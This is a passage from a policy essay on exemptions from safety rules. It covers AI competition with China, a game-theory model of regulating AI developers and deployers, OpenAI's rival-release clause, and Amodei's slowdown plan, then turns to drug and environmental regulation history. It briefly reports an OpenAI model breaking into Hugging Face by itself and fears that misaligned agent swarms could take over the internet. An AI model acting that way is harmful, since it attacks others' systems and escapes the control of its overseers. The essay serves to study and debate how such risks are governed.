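The figures also come from a period when people did nearly all the work of building AI. If AI systems now help build their successors, a small lead could grow instead of disappearing. This is probably the best reply to Abiri, since even people who want to slow down believe this process has begun. But it supports exempting internal research much more than releasing a product early.

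The spread of AI abilities undermines safety duties too. If a Chinese open-weight model will offer everyone the same dangerous help in four months, an American safeguard against that help provides about four months of protection. This is a fair objection for help with weapons, and it means the duty needs international support to work for long. It applies less to a model that breaks into other people's computers by itself, as an OpenAI model did in the summer, because a developer that catches this in testing prevents that break-in whatever anyone else does.

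On balance, the argument from national competition could justify exempting a leading developer if a safety requirement actually interrupts its internal work, but it is too general to excuse a company that only wants to release its next product two months earlier.

### Exempting the model's maker but not its customers

Legislators who worry about competition sometimes seek a compromise that exempts the companies that build general-purpose models and regulates only the businesses that deploy them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* uses game theory to show how this can make products less safe than they would be with no rule.

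The model has a regulator, a generalist that builds a general-purpose system, and a specialist that adapts it, say for hospitals. The regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies then bargain over how to divide the product's revenue. The generalist decides how much performance and safety to build in, and the specialist decides how much to add. Either can walk away, in which case both get nothing.

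In the simplest version, only safety counts. If the generalist brings safety to *b* and the specialist raises it to *s*, the payoffs are:

- Generalist: *δrs* − *c*₀*b*²
- Specialist: (1 − *δ*)*rs* − *c*₁(*s* − *b*)²

Here *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, *δ* is the generalist's share of that revenue, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ set the cost of safety work, which rises faster as a company does more of it. The table uses invented numbers, with revenue of 4 per unit, an equal split fixed in advance, and costs of 1.

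| Rule | Safety after the generalist's work | Final safety | Generalist's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Specialist must reach 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.20 | 0.64 |
| Generalist must reach 1.1, specialist 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.19 | 3.19 |

Without a rule, each company adds one unit of safety because it earns money by doing so. If the law makes the specialist reach 1.6 whatever the generalist does, the generalist can do no safety work and still collect half the revenue. The specialist then has to do all the work, and because its costs rise steeply, it stops at the legal minimum, so final safety falls from 2.0 to 1.6. In this example, any minimum between 1.5 and 2.0 lowers safety. Below 1.5, the generalist earns more by doing its usual share, and above 2.0, the specialist would drop out unless the generalist did some of the work.

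A rule that binds both companies gives the safest product, and both earn more than they would with no rule. Each wants the other to do more safety work, and the rule commits both to doing it. The paper finds that regulation can backfire across a wide range of settings, provided that the generalist would do some safety work without regulation and the specialist would make a profit.

The model has only one generalist, so it can't show what happens when developers or countries compete. It also assumes that regulators can measure safety and enforce the minimum. In the simplest version, revenue rises with safety, but customers may pay little to prevent a disaster that would mostly hurt other people. If they pay nothing, the generalist has no safety work to cut back, and the effect disappears. Despite these limits, the paper gives a legislature good reason to ask what AI developers would stop doing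 if only their customers had to comply, though it doesn't prove that exempting developers is dangerous.

### Losing to a careless developer

Safety measures can be a real handicap against a competitor that skips them. After one of its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. The monitoring requires roughly 20% more computing, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI also paused training for about two weeks. A rival with the same number of chips and no monitoring could do noticeably more research.

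How much a safety requirement hurts a developer's ability to compete depends on the rival. Brookings reports that the Chinese company Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud companies plan to spend $650 billion in one year. On average, each American company would spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba, although much of that money pays for computers that serve ordinary customers. An American developer with that kind of support can afford to spend a fifth more on monitoring and still have more computing power than Alibaba. A careless American rival with equal resources is a greater threat, but a law requiring both companies to monitor would remove that threat.

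Responsible practices can also help a company recruit. Amodei writes that thousands of candidates have joined Anthropic, many because of such practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, which makes those companies more interested in adopting the practices. He has an obvious interest in telling this story, and it concerns hiring, where employees can see how the company operates. Customers who can't tell a well-tested model from a badly tested one are less likely to reward careful testing.

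Some companies have written an exemption for this situation into their own safety policies. OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The April 2025 version allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

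These conditions are stricter than anything in the usual argument about racing China, but they have a gap. Imagine four companies whose safeguards score 90 out of 100, and a fifth that releases a dangerous system with safeguards that score 40. Under such a clause, each of the four could drop to 41 and truthfully say that it was still more protective than the fifth and that its own reduction added little to the danger. Together, they would lower the whole industry to roughly the level of its worst member.

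OpenAI also judges its own claim. It confirms the facts about the rival, assesses the risk and announces the result. Outsiders can object, but they may not know enough to make a good case. If the rival's model has open weights, anybody can download it and test its safeguards, but only the developer of a closed model knows exactly what safeguards it has.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how, in November, the company let Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire begin evaluating its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. These outside organisations could check OpenAI's claims about its own safeguards, but not its claims about a competitor's. An evaluator with access to both companies could compare their safeguards if its contracts allowed it. A regulator that received safety reports from both could also compare them, which is a strong reason to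 let the regulator decide whether a rival's conduct justifies an exemption.

The clause still seems to be in force, though OpenAI is rewriting the framework that contains it. In May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for legal compliance, it called the existing one the foundation of its approach. It announced the rewrite in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still judged a new model by the existing framework's thresholds and linked to the April 2025 version.

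Other companies have had similar provisions. Anthropic said in its October 2024 policy that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. It promised that, if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Both companies have since revised their policies. Anthropic's promise to seek regulation was sensible because regulation could deal with the careless rival, while lowering Anthropic's own safeguards would only have reduced its competitive disadvantage.

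### Slowing down together

In September 2026, the head of Anthropic proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) to deal with competition by having everyone slow down. He gives two reasons. AI progress has sped up sharply since about the summer because AI increasingly helps to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident showed what a swarm of misaligned agents can do. He fears that within six to twelve months such a swarm could be able to take over the entire internet. He wants companies to keep training models but take long enough to make them safe and have outsiders confirm it. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the risk.

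The plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to that of employees, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what others did. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. Amodei admits that some of the coordination between companies is legally difficult and needs government support. Competition law is the likely obstacle, since an agreement between rivals to hold back their products can closely resemble a cartel. The companies might therefore need an exemption from competition law to coordinate on safety, and under the EU's rules they would have to prove that they qualified for it.

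Amodei would limit any slowdown because of competition with China. As Bauschard summarises the essay, democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei warns that if they slowed by more, those projects would run the risks that American companies were avoiding, and might give China military dominance. This argument supports a limit on the total delay for everyone, not an exemption for any single company. Amodei also wants to raise that limit. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres. He wrote that these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

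ABC News reports that a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, and that the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook. In the same article, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. Her question is a good one because a limit based on the American lead gives China little reason to slow down. The more China slowed down, the more room American companies would have, and China would still be behind.

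Chinese developers feel the same pressure. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his own programming within a year. He keeps working on it because he believes other companies would build the same systems if he stopped. He also doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI cheaply and openly. If a competitor's refusal to stop is enough to justify an exemption, then DeepSeek deserves one as much as any American company, and companies in both countries could skip testing.

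Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) makes the more personal charge that Anthropic gains from rules on others. The charge is plausible even though it comes from a state newspaper. Chip controls would hold back cheaper competitors, and rules that are easy for a rich company to follow may be hard for a poor one. In the invented example with the hospital specialist, the generalist's payoff rises from 3.00 to 3.20 when the rule binds only its customer. But Chhabra testified that Anthropic refuses to sell to companies with majority Chinese ownership anywhere in the world, and so loses customers. The legislation Amodei outlined in November would also subject Anthropic to compulsory audits, resident evaluators and limits on how fast AI may improve AI.

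Companies that ask for exemptions and companies that ask for rules both have commercial motives. Those motives don't make their claims false, but they are a reason not to take the companies at their word. Governments can check what companies say about China. The American and Chinese governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes, and IFP, an American think tank, recommends that they use their talks to write joint guidelines and prepare ways of verifying them. If those talks produce limits that both sides can verify, American developers will no longer be able to say that their Chinese rivals face none.

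## How did exemptions in drug regulation grow?

Arguments for exemptions based on speed and competition depend on forecasts, and AI rules are too new to show how such exemptions turn out. Drug regulation has a much longer record. In the United States, a company must prove that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, so the company bears the burden of persuasion and the drug stays off the market by default. Congress and regulators have made several large exceptions to this rule, and there is data on what followed.

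The rule dates from 1962. Congress was already looking at drug prices and false advertising when news spread that thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe, had caused severe birth defects. Until then, a company had to show only that its drug was safe. The new law also required evidence of effectiveness from well-controlled studies, which an official quoted by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls "a revolutionary requirement". Congress also told FDA to review the drugs it had approved since 1938 on safety alone. By 1984, FDA had found that roughly three in ten of the products it re-examined were ineffective.

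### What waiting for proof costs

Proof takes years, and patients whom a drug would have helped can die in the meantime. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) argues that the FDA kills more people than it saves. As evidence, it compares new drugs before and after 1962, the United States with other countries, and approved with "off-label" uses of drugs. Its main historical source is the economist Sam Peltzman, who in 1973 published what the paper calls the first serious cost-benefit study of the FDA. Peltzman found that the number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half after 1962, and concluded that patients lost more by missing out on new drugs than they gained by avoiding useless ones.

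The law was meant to cause some of that fall. But if about three in ten of the older drugs were useless, keeping out drugs like them would have cut the number of new drugs by about 30%, not by more than half. The rest may be good drugs that companies gave up on, or a slowdown in discovery that would have happened anyway. Peltzman's comparison can't fully separate these explanations, but it is a good reason to believe that the burden of proof kept some good drugs off the market.

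The other comparisons are weaker today. Doctors may prescribe a drug off-label for other diseases once FDA has approved it for one, so every drug used this way has already passed a safety review for its first use. This weakens critics' argument that off-label prescribing shows medicine can manage without proof for every use. On the comparison with other countries, FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) reports that 32 of the 46 new drugs its main drug centre approved in 2025 reached Americans first. That count leaves out drugs that companies never developed because of the cost of proof, which is the loss Peltzman worried about most.

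### Selling first and confirming later

The complaint about delay was most urgent during the HIV epidemic, when people were dying while promising drugs were still in trials. FDA responded in 1992 with accelerated approval, which is open to drugs for serious diseases that offer an advantage over existing treatments. The maker still has to persuade FDA, but it can do so by showing something easier, such as a tumour shrinking or a patient's immune cells recovering, if that indirect measure is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. It must then run confirmatory trials to find out whether patients live longer or feel better.

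Some patients benefited greatly from accelerated approval. Saquinavir, the first HIV protease inhibitor, received it in December 1995. As doctors began to combine protease inhibitors with older drugs, the American death rate from HIV fell by nearly half between 1996 and 1997. Imatinib, a pill for chronic myeloid leukaemia, received accelerated approval in 2001, and a later trial confirmed that it worked. HCPLive reports a study of 177 confirmatory trials, which found that they took a median of 3.5 years after approval. Without accelerated approval, patients might have waited about that long for a good drug. The wait might also have been shorter, because patients have more reason to join a trial when they can't get the drug from their doctor.

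That reluctance is one reason to worry about the promised trials. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a review by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), counted 278 accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2021. Of these, 104 had at least one unfinished trial, and 35 of the 104 had a trial past its original completion date. Four of those 35 had trials between five and nearly twelve years late.

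The study in HCPLive gives a higher rate because it leaves out trials that were not due yet. Of 100 trials that companies had finished or should have finished by September 2021, 54 were late. Outside cancer, 93% were late, compared with 46% for cancer drugs, according to ConsultantLive. Both counts use deadlines that may since have moved because, according to MedPath, the FDA has let companies revise their milestones.

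By the inspector general's count, 13% of the approvals (about 36) had ended in withdrawal, half of them since January 2021. FDA and the companies had probably left weak approvals alone until people began to pay attention, since it seems unlikely that so many drugs happened to fail at once after almost thirty years. Once a drug has accelerated approval, inaction keeps it on sale instead of off the market, and FDA has to act to remove it. An AI developer allowed to release a model now and test it later would benefit from the same default.

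The delays were also expensive. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurers, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on 18 drugs with overdue trials. Some of that money may have bought effective treatment, but nobody could tell how much.

The best-known failure is aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that FDA approved in 2021 because it cleared protein deposits from the brain. FDA's outside advisers had voted against it (AJMC, 2025), and the maker abandoned the drug in 2024. The inspector general later examined 24 accelerated approvals and had concerns about how FDA had handled three (HHS OIG, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*). That is troubling, but it hardly suggests that the programme was out of control.

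The totals allow a rough test of whether the programme was worthwhile. If all 104 approvals with unfinished trials eventually fail, and the 36 withdrawals are added to them, about 138 of the 278 would remain, or half. Early access would then be worthwhile on average if a good drug arriving early did at least as much good as a bad drug did harm. If only the 36 withdrawals, or 13%, were bad, a bad drug could do almost seven times as much harm as a good one did good, and the programme would still be worthwhile. This test favours the programme because it counts the remaining drugs as good, and a drug can stay on the market without having proved much. Even so, the record supports allowing some proof to come after approval, provided that it is eventually produced.

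Congress tightened oversight of confirmatory trials in 2022. In September, BioPharma Dive reported that legislators had left stricter deadlines and withdrawal powers out of a bill renewing FDA's funding, but Congress passed a reform in December. It lets FDA require that confirmatory trials be under way before approval, and companies must report on their progress every six months, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. It also gave FDA a quicker procedure for withdrawals. Confirmatory trials take a median of 3.5 years to complete, so the first ones under the new law were only due to finish around the middle of 2026, and it is too early to say how well the law works.

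### When most drugs take a fast lane

In 2025, 11 of the 46 new drugs (24%) came through accelerated approval. Three other programmes offer closer contact with FDA, intensive advice or a shorter review, and 33 of the 46 drugs (72%) used at least one of the four. These three speed up development and review without lowering the standard of proof, so their growth is much less worrying than that of accelerated approval.

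In 2025 the FDA added the national priority voucher, which aims to cut reviews from 10–12 months to one or two for companies whose products serve national health priorities. The first decision under the program helped bring back an old antibiotic that was in short supply. Companies still have to show that their drugs are safe and effective, but officials have far less time to find flaws in the evidence, and they choose who gets a voucher partly for reasons unrelated to that evidence.

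The agency has also had fewer people to do this work. BioSpace's *Consistency in the Chaos* (2025) reports that it lost 3,500 staff and more than half of its senior leadership within nine months, while approvals continued at about the usual rate. The steady rate suggests that the losses didn't cause long delays, but it doesn't show whether the reviews were as careful as before.

Since September 2025, the FDA has published the letters explaining why it turned down new drugs, which makes it more accountable for refusals. It turned down 18 new drugs that year, at least temporarily.

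### Orphan drugs

A company may never earn back the cost of developing a drug that only a few thousand people need. The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 therefore offers incentives to develop drugs for rare diseases, which it now defines mainly as those affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans. A company with an approved orphan drug gets seven years without competition from the same drug for the same disease, along with tax credits and relief from fees. Orphan status doesn't exempt the company from proving that the drug is safe and effective, so the growing use of that status doesn't show that the standard of proof has weakened.

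Our World in Data's *New drugs approved in the United States, by designations* (2025) points out that a drug can have several designations at once, but in 2025 orphan drugs did not receive accelerated approval more often than other new drugs. By the FDA's lists, 5 of the 23 new orphan drugs received it, compared with 6 of the 23 other new drugs.

The orphan programme can show how companies respond to a threshold that is worth money. DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Orphan Drugs* puts the orphan share of new approvals at 51% to 58% in each year from 2020 to 2024 and at exactly half in 2025, for a total of 154 of 291 new drugs over the six years. This programme for neglected diseases now covers about half of all new drugs partly because its incentives worked as Congress hoped.

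Critics suspect that companies also divide common diseases into small groups to get under the limit. Lung cancer is too common to qualify, but lung cancer with a particular mutation may be rare enough. Two of the 23 orphan drugs on FDA's list of 2025 approvals, Ibtrozi and Hyrnuo, are fairly clear cases of this. The other orphan cancer drugs on the list that target a mutation treat cancers that are rare anyway, such as acute myeloid leukaemia.

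Even those two are not necessarily abuses. To get orphan status for part of a common disease, a company has to show that something about the drug makes it unsuitable for the remaining patients. A drug that acts on one mutation can legitimately meet that requirement, and researchers have been moving towards such drugs for scientific reasons. A small patient group also doesn't guarantee the status. Hernexeos, another 2025 drug for lung cancer with mutations in the same gene as Hyrnuo's, is not on the orphan list. But once a drug has orphan status, it keeps it even if the number of patients later rises above 200,000.

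One year of approvals is a small sample, and the concern is with companies that would have developed their drugs without the incentives. For AI, the lesson is mainly about how to draft exemptions. If a law exempts models "for a limited use", developers will find limited uses. Requiring them to explain why a model would not serve a wider use might keep out the artificially narrow ones.

### Pharmacies that became factories

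Pharmacists have always made some medicines themselves, a practice called compounding. They might leave out a dye that a patient is allergic to, or turn a tablet into a liquid for a child. Requiring clinical trials for a single bottle would be absurd, so federal regulators mostly left compounding to the states. But Hamburg (2013), then head of the FDA, told Congress in *A Continuing Investigation into the Fungal Meningitis Outbreak* that some pharmacies had gone well beyond such compounding by the early 1990s.

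In 1992, FDA issued guidelines distinguishing drug compounding from manufacturing. The industry objected, and bills to limit FDA's oversight gathered support. One introduced in 1994 had a single co-sponsor, a similar one in 1995 had 141, and a broader bill in 1996 had 205. In 1997, Congress wrote the exemption into law, freeing compounded drugs that met certain conditions from approval before sale, the manufacturing standards for drug companies, and the requirement to carry full directions for use. The US Supreme Court struck down the law's restrictions on advertising in 2002, and lower courts disagreed about whether the rest survived. In 2013, FDA Commissioner Margaret Hamburg said it was unclear in which parts of the country the law was in force.

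A pharmacy could act as if it qualified for this exemption without applying for it, and many pharmacies had no duty to register with FDA or open their records to inspectors. Under the ordinary legal rule, a pharmacy that FDA took to court would have had to prove that it met the exemption's conditions. But FDA first had to find out that the pharmacy existed and what it was selling.

Meanwhile, the compounding business grew. The Congressional Research Service's *Compounded Drugs* found no reliable count of compounded drugs or of the firms making them, because nobody had to report either. But one large compounder, PharMEDium, said it supplied 2,300 hospitals. In a government survey, 68% of hospitals said they had turned to compounded drugs because of a shortage. In FDA tests of non-random samples, about a third of the compounded drugs failed, compared with 2% of ordinary commercial ones.

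There were fairly clear warnings before 2012. Hamburg listed incidents in 2001, 2005, 2007 and 2011 that had killed 18 patients in total. Then, in 2012, the New England Compounding Center shipped contaminated steroid injections, mostly for back pain, and patients in 20 states developed fungal meningitis and other infections. *Notes from the Field*, by McCotter, Smith and colleagues, gives a final count of 753 cases. A year after the outbreak, CDC (2013), the federal public health agency, reported 64 deaths, while federal prosecutors later spoke of more than 100. The counts differ partly because it is hard to decide which deaths the infection caused. Doctors followed one group of 455 patients for a year, during which 35 died, and attributed 24 of those deaths to the infection.

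The company was also committing fraud. *Former Director of Operations for New England Compounding Center Sentenced* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts) describes staff making it look as if the company was filling prescriptions for individual patients while it shipped drugs in bulk for over a decade. The exemption was arguably also at fault, because the company had more than 20,000 customers and could hardly have passed for a local pharmacy if it had needed to register and show its records.

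FDA had not used all its powers, either. In *Pharmacy Compounding*, a presentation for the consumer group Public Citizen, Sorscher calls the episode "a failure of enforcement", and Hamburg conceded that the agency could be more aggressive within its existing powers. When FDA finally inspected 55 pharmacies, it recorded objectionable conditions at 43. Several delayed or refused access to their records, and inspectors needed warrants for two. By then, enforcing the law by closing the largest compounders would have left hospitals short of drugs.

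Congress changed the law in November 2013. A pharmacy that fills prescriptions for individual patients keeps the old exemption. A company that wants to make sterile drugs in bulk without such prescriptions can register as an "outsourcing facility". It still doesn't need approval for each drug, but it must meet manufacturing standards, accept FDA inspections and report serious injuries. This is a sensible fix because it lets large compounders keep supplying the hospitals that needed them, but gives the larger exemption only to companies the regulator can monitor.

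The boundary has continued to cause trouble. Compounders may generally copy an approved drug while it is in shortage, so they sold copies of the weight-loss drugs semaglutide and tirzepatide on a huge scale. They lost that permission in the first half of 2025, after FDA declared both shortages over.

### Supplements and the government's burden

Dietary supplements are the closest this field has come to an experiment in putting the burden on the regulator. Vitamins, herbs and similar products looked more like food than medicine, and in the early 1990s many consumers feared that the FDA would take them off the market. In response, the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 let companies sell supplements without first proving them safe or effective.

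To remove a supplement as unsafe, FDA generally has to show that it presents "a significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury". Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the government "shall bear the burden of proof on each element" in any such case, and the judge decides the matter without deferring to FDA. Ingredients new to the market are treated somewhat more strictly. A product containing one is unlawful if there is too little information to give reasonable assurance that the ingredient is safe, but the government also has to prove that the information is inadequate.

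The industry disputes that this was a favour. SupplySide Supplement Journal's *FD&C* cites Peter Hutt, a lawyer who wrote on the Act for a trade association, as saying that the government carries the same burden for ordinary food. That is true of foods such as carrots, but companies usually have to establish the safety of a new food additive before using it. FDA had been applying that rule to supplement ingredients until the 1994 Act exempted them. The Act therefore did shift the burden from companies to the government, though the earlier rule was less strict than the one for drugs.

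Annual sales have since grown from $4 billion to more than $50 billion, according to *Dexter Introduces Bill to Bring Transparency to Multi-Billion Dollar Supplement Industry* (Congresswoman Maxine Dexter's office, 2026). *Dietary Supplements* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2005) put the number of products at about 4,000 in 1994 and more than 29,000 by about 2000. *Regulation of Dietary Supplements* (Congressional Research Service, 2014) put it at roughly 55,000 by 2009, and FDA now estimates more than 100,000, according to *Durbin Introduces Legislation To Improve Transparency And Safety Of Dietary Supplements* (Senator Dick Durbin's office). These counts are all partly guesses, because companies don't have to tell FDA what they sell. The Institute of Medicine also reported about 1,000 new products a year, which could not have added 25,000 in six years.

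The first big test of the government's burden was ephedra, a herbal stimulant that people took to lose weight. FDA banned it in 2004, ten years after the Act, arguing that it had to show evidence of a risk, not that ephedra had injured particular people (Federal Register, 2004). Manufacturers sued. In 2005 a court rejected FDA's way of weighing risks against benefits, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2006 (FDA Law Blog, *U.S. District Court Rules on FDA Ephedra Rulemaking*). It therefore took twelve years to establish that the government could meet its burden for one ingredient, and a judge noted that FDA's analysis did not cover any other supplement.

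*Unapproved Pharmaceutical Ingredients Included in Dietary Supplements* cites an estimate that supplements cause 23,000 emergency visits and 2,000 hospital admissions a year. More than three-quarters of American adults take supplements, so there is roughly one emergency visit a year for every 9,000 users. By comparison, proving 100,000 products safe in advance would cost two years of the industry's entire sales, even at $1 million each. For products that are mostly vitamins, leaving the burden of persuasion with the government, as the Act does, is defensible.

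Leaving the government without information is harder to defend. *A Framework for Developing Intake and Use Guidance for Dietary Supplement Bioactives* explains that a 2006 law requires companies to report serious injuries to FDA within 15 days. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found in 2009 that reports had increased but still advised FDA to ask for more authority. In 2023 FDA received just over 2,000 reports of harm, serious or not, and estimated the true number of cases at more than 50,000, which means it learns of perhaps one case in 25.

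Bills now before both houses of Congress would require supplement companies to register their products, including ingredients and labels. NutraIngredients' *Mid-year 2026* (2026) notes that this is Durbin's third attempt, and his bill was still in committee in July. Congress gave the government the burden of proof more than thirty years ago, but FDA is still asking for a list of the products it might have to make a case against.

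FDA may widen the exemption for dietary supplements. At a public meeting in March 2026, it discussed whether supplements may contain ingredients made by newer methods, such as growing cells or engineering microbes. According to *FDA Considers Modernizing Dietary Supplements Regulatory Pathway* (2026), the meeting suggests that FDA is willing to revisit its long-standing interpretation of the Act, though it has not committed to doing so. FDA has also told companies that it will relax enforcement of the rule on where they must print the disclaimer that FDA has not evaluated their health claims, according to Bureau Veritas' *DSHEA Disclaimer Enforcement Discretion* (2026).

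FDA is moving the other way on a related exemption. A company can add a substance to food without approval if experts generally recognise it as safe, and at present the company can decide that they do without telling anyone. FDA planned to propose a rule in December 2026 that would require companies to notify it of every new substance they treat this way. Companies could still make the first judgement themselves.

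## How did exemptions in environmental law grow?

Drug regulators loosened a rule that covered every new product, but most of the power plants, chemicals and oil wells that environmental regulators were supposed to control in the 1970s already existed. The US Congress exempted many of them, usually because it expected old plants to close soon or officials to finish a study soon. Some environmental exemptions stayed small, such as the relief that followed the 1973 car-emissions case and the permission to keep using methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. Others lasted for decades or spread to whole industries.

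### Old power plants

The Clean Air Act of 1970 told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set strict national emission limits for new power plants and factories. An existing plant had to meet only state limits, which were often much looser, until its owner modified it in a way that increased its emissions. In 1977 Congress added a permit system that required the best available pollution controls for major new plants and major modifications. Sparing existing plants made economic sense because it costs less to design controls into a new plant than to add them to an old one. Legislators also expected the old plants to close before long.

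EPA's regulations said that "routine maintenance, repair and replacement" did not count as a modification. This sensibly spared utilities from applying for a permit before changing a worn valve. But an owner that replaces a power plant's parts one after another can run it almost indefinitely. The exemption gave owners a reason to do this, because a new coal plant needed expensive pollution controls and an old one did not.

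In the 1980s, Wisconsin Electric wanted to replace steam drums and other large parts at its Port Washington plant so that the five coal units there, which dated from between 1935 and 1950, could run until 2010. EPA decided that this was not routine maintenance, and a federal appeals court agreed in 1990. The court accepted EPA's method of weighing the nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost of the work. This test is reasonable but rarely gives a clear answer in advance, so a utility could call an expensive project routine maintenance and wait to see whether anyone objected.

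Courts mostly required the utility to prove that its work had been routine. But the utility did not have to ask EPA first, so it had to prove this only if EPA discovered the work, often many years later. In 1999 the government began suing utilities over projects from the previous two decades. It sued Duke Energy in 2000. The US Supreme Court ruled against Duke in 2007 on how to measure an increase in emissions, and the company did not settle until 2015.

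In 2003, EPA also tried to widen the exemption with a rule that would have automatically treated replacing equipment as routine if it cost no more than 20% of the price of a new unit. In principle, five such projects could have rebuilt the unit. The appeals court in Washington struck the rule down in 2006 because the Act covers "any physical change" that increases emissions. In July 2026, the same court upheld a policy from President Trump's first term on how to decide whether a modification triggers a new review, but left room for lawsuits over particular cases, according to *DC Circuit upholds Pruitt-era EPA air permitting policy* (Guillén, 2026). Utilities and environmental groups still disagree about what counts as changing a plant, more than fifty years after the Act.

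The exemption clearly kept old plants running, but its effect on pollution is harder to establish. The economists Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue studied 44 utilities from 1969 to 1983 and estimated that stricter rules for new plants had raised the average age of the utilities' equipment by about three years, but they found no significant increase in total emissions. Later work by James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram suggests that when enforcement became more likely, owners of plants vulnerable to it invested less in them, again with no clear effect on emissions. Strict enforcement when a plant is modified can therefore discourage modernisation and still not make the plant any cleaner.

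According to GAO, generating units that had started up by 1978 produced 45% of the electricity from fossil fuels in 2010 but 75% of the sulphur dioxide. They emitted more than three and a half times as much per megawatt-hour as newer units. These figures show how much pollution came from plants that Congress had expected to close. They don't show how much there would have been without the exemption, because some old plants would have stayed open with new controls and others would have been replaced by newer coal plants.

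The EU's AI Act likewise exempts most existing high-risk systems until their design changes significantly. Companies modify software far more often than they modify boilers, so disputes over what counts as a significant change could begin within months.

### Existing chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left about 62,000 chemicals on the American market without a safety review. EPA could not have reviewed them all at once, but Congress set no timetable and made the agency prove that a substance was dangerous. To restrict a substance, EPA had to show that it presented an "unreasonable risk", taking costs into account, and then choose the least burdensome restriction that would deal with the risk. To make a company test a substance, EPA generally needed evidence that it might be harmful or that many people were exposed to it, so the agency needed some data before it could require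 more.

Asbestos should have been easy to ban, since doctors had known for decades that it caused cancer. After ten years of preparation, EPA issued a ban in 1989 on almost all products containing it. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) an appeals court threw out most of the ban. The court held that EPA had not properly considered less burdensome options, such as warning labels or controls in factories, and had not justified the costs.

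EPA had estimated that the whole ban would save 148 to 202 lives over 13 years at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, or about $2 million to $5 million for each life. American agencies commonly accept costs in that range. The court looked at individual products and found some that cost far more for each life saved. Banning asbestos pipes, shingles and roof coatings would have cost $200 million to $300 million and saved about seven lives, and the judges remarked that more than twice as many people would die from swallowing toothpicks in the same period. They had a point about those three products, but EPA had to satisfy the court for each product and each alternative. If it could not do that for asbestos, it had little hope of doing so for a chemical that scientists had hardly studied.

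EPA did not ban another existing chemical under this power until Congress changed the law. In 2005 GAO reported that EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 substances and restricted five. Nobody knows how much harm the other substances did, because most had never undergone the tests that might have revealed it.

In 2016, Congress removed the least-burdensome requirement, told EPA to judge a chemical's risk without considering cost, and let it order tests without first finding a risk. EPA must now keep at least 20 high-priority substances under review and normally has about three years for each. In 2024, it used the reformed law to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that companies still imported. But an existing chemical stays on the market until EPA reaches a decision, and at 20 reviews every three years, EPA would need more than 6,000 years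 to review the roughly 42,000 chemicals in active use. Most of them probably don't need a full review, but someone needs enough information about them to identify the ones that do.

The European Union decided to end a similar exemption for about 100,000 substances that were on its market before September 1981. Under REACH, a regulation adopted in 2006, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and submit safety data. Without the data, the company may not sell the substance, a rule known in the regulation as "No data, no market". Companies had to register existing chemicals by deadlines in 2010, 2013 and 2018, starting with those made or imported in the largest volumes. By the last deadline, they had registered more than 21,000 substances.

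REACH changed the burden of production and the default, but it left much of the burden of persuasion with the authorities, which still generally have to show an unacceptable risk before they restrict a substance. A company has to persuade them to allow continued use only for certain especially dangerous chemicals. Registration also doesn't guarantee good evidence. German government scientists examined files on high-volume chemicals and found that about a third lacked required information. But an authority can ask for the missing information when a file exists, whereas EPA had spent decades without files to check. The EU also required files for substances already in use, which suggests that a legislature can undo grandfathering if it gives companies time and starts with the largest risks.

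### Oil and gas

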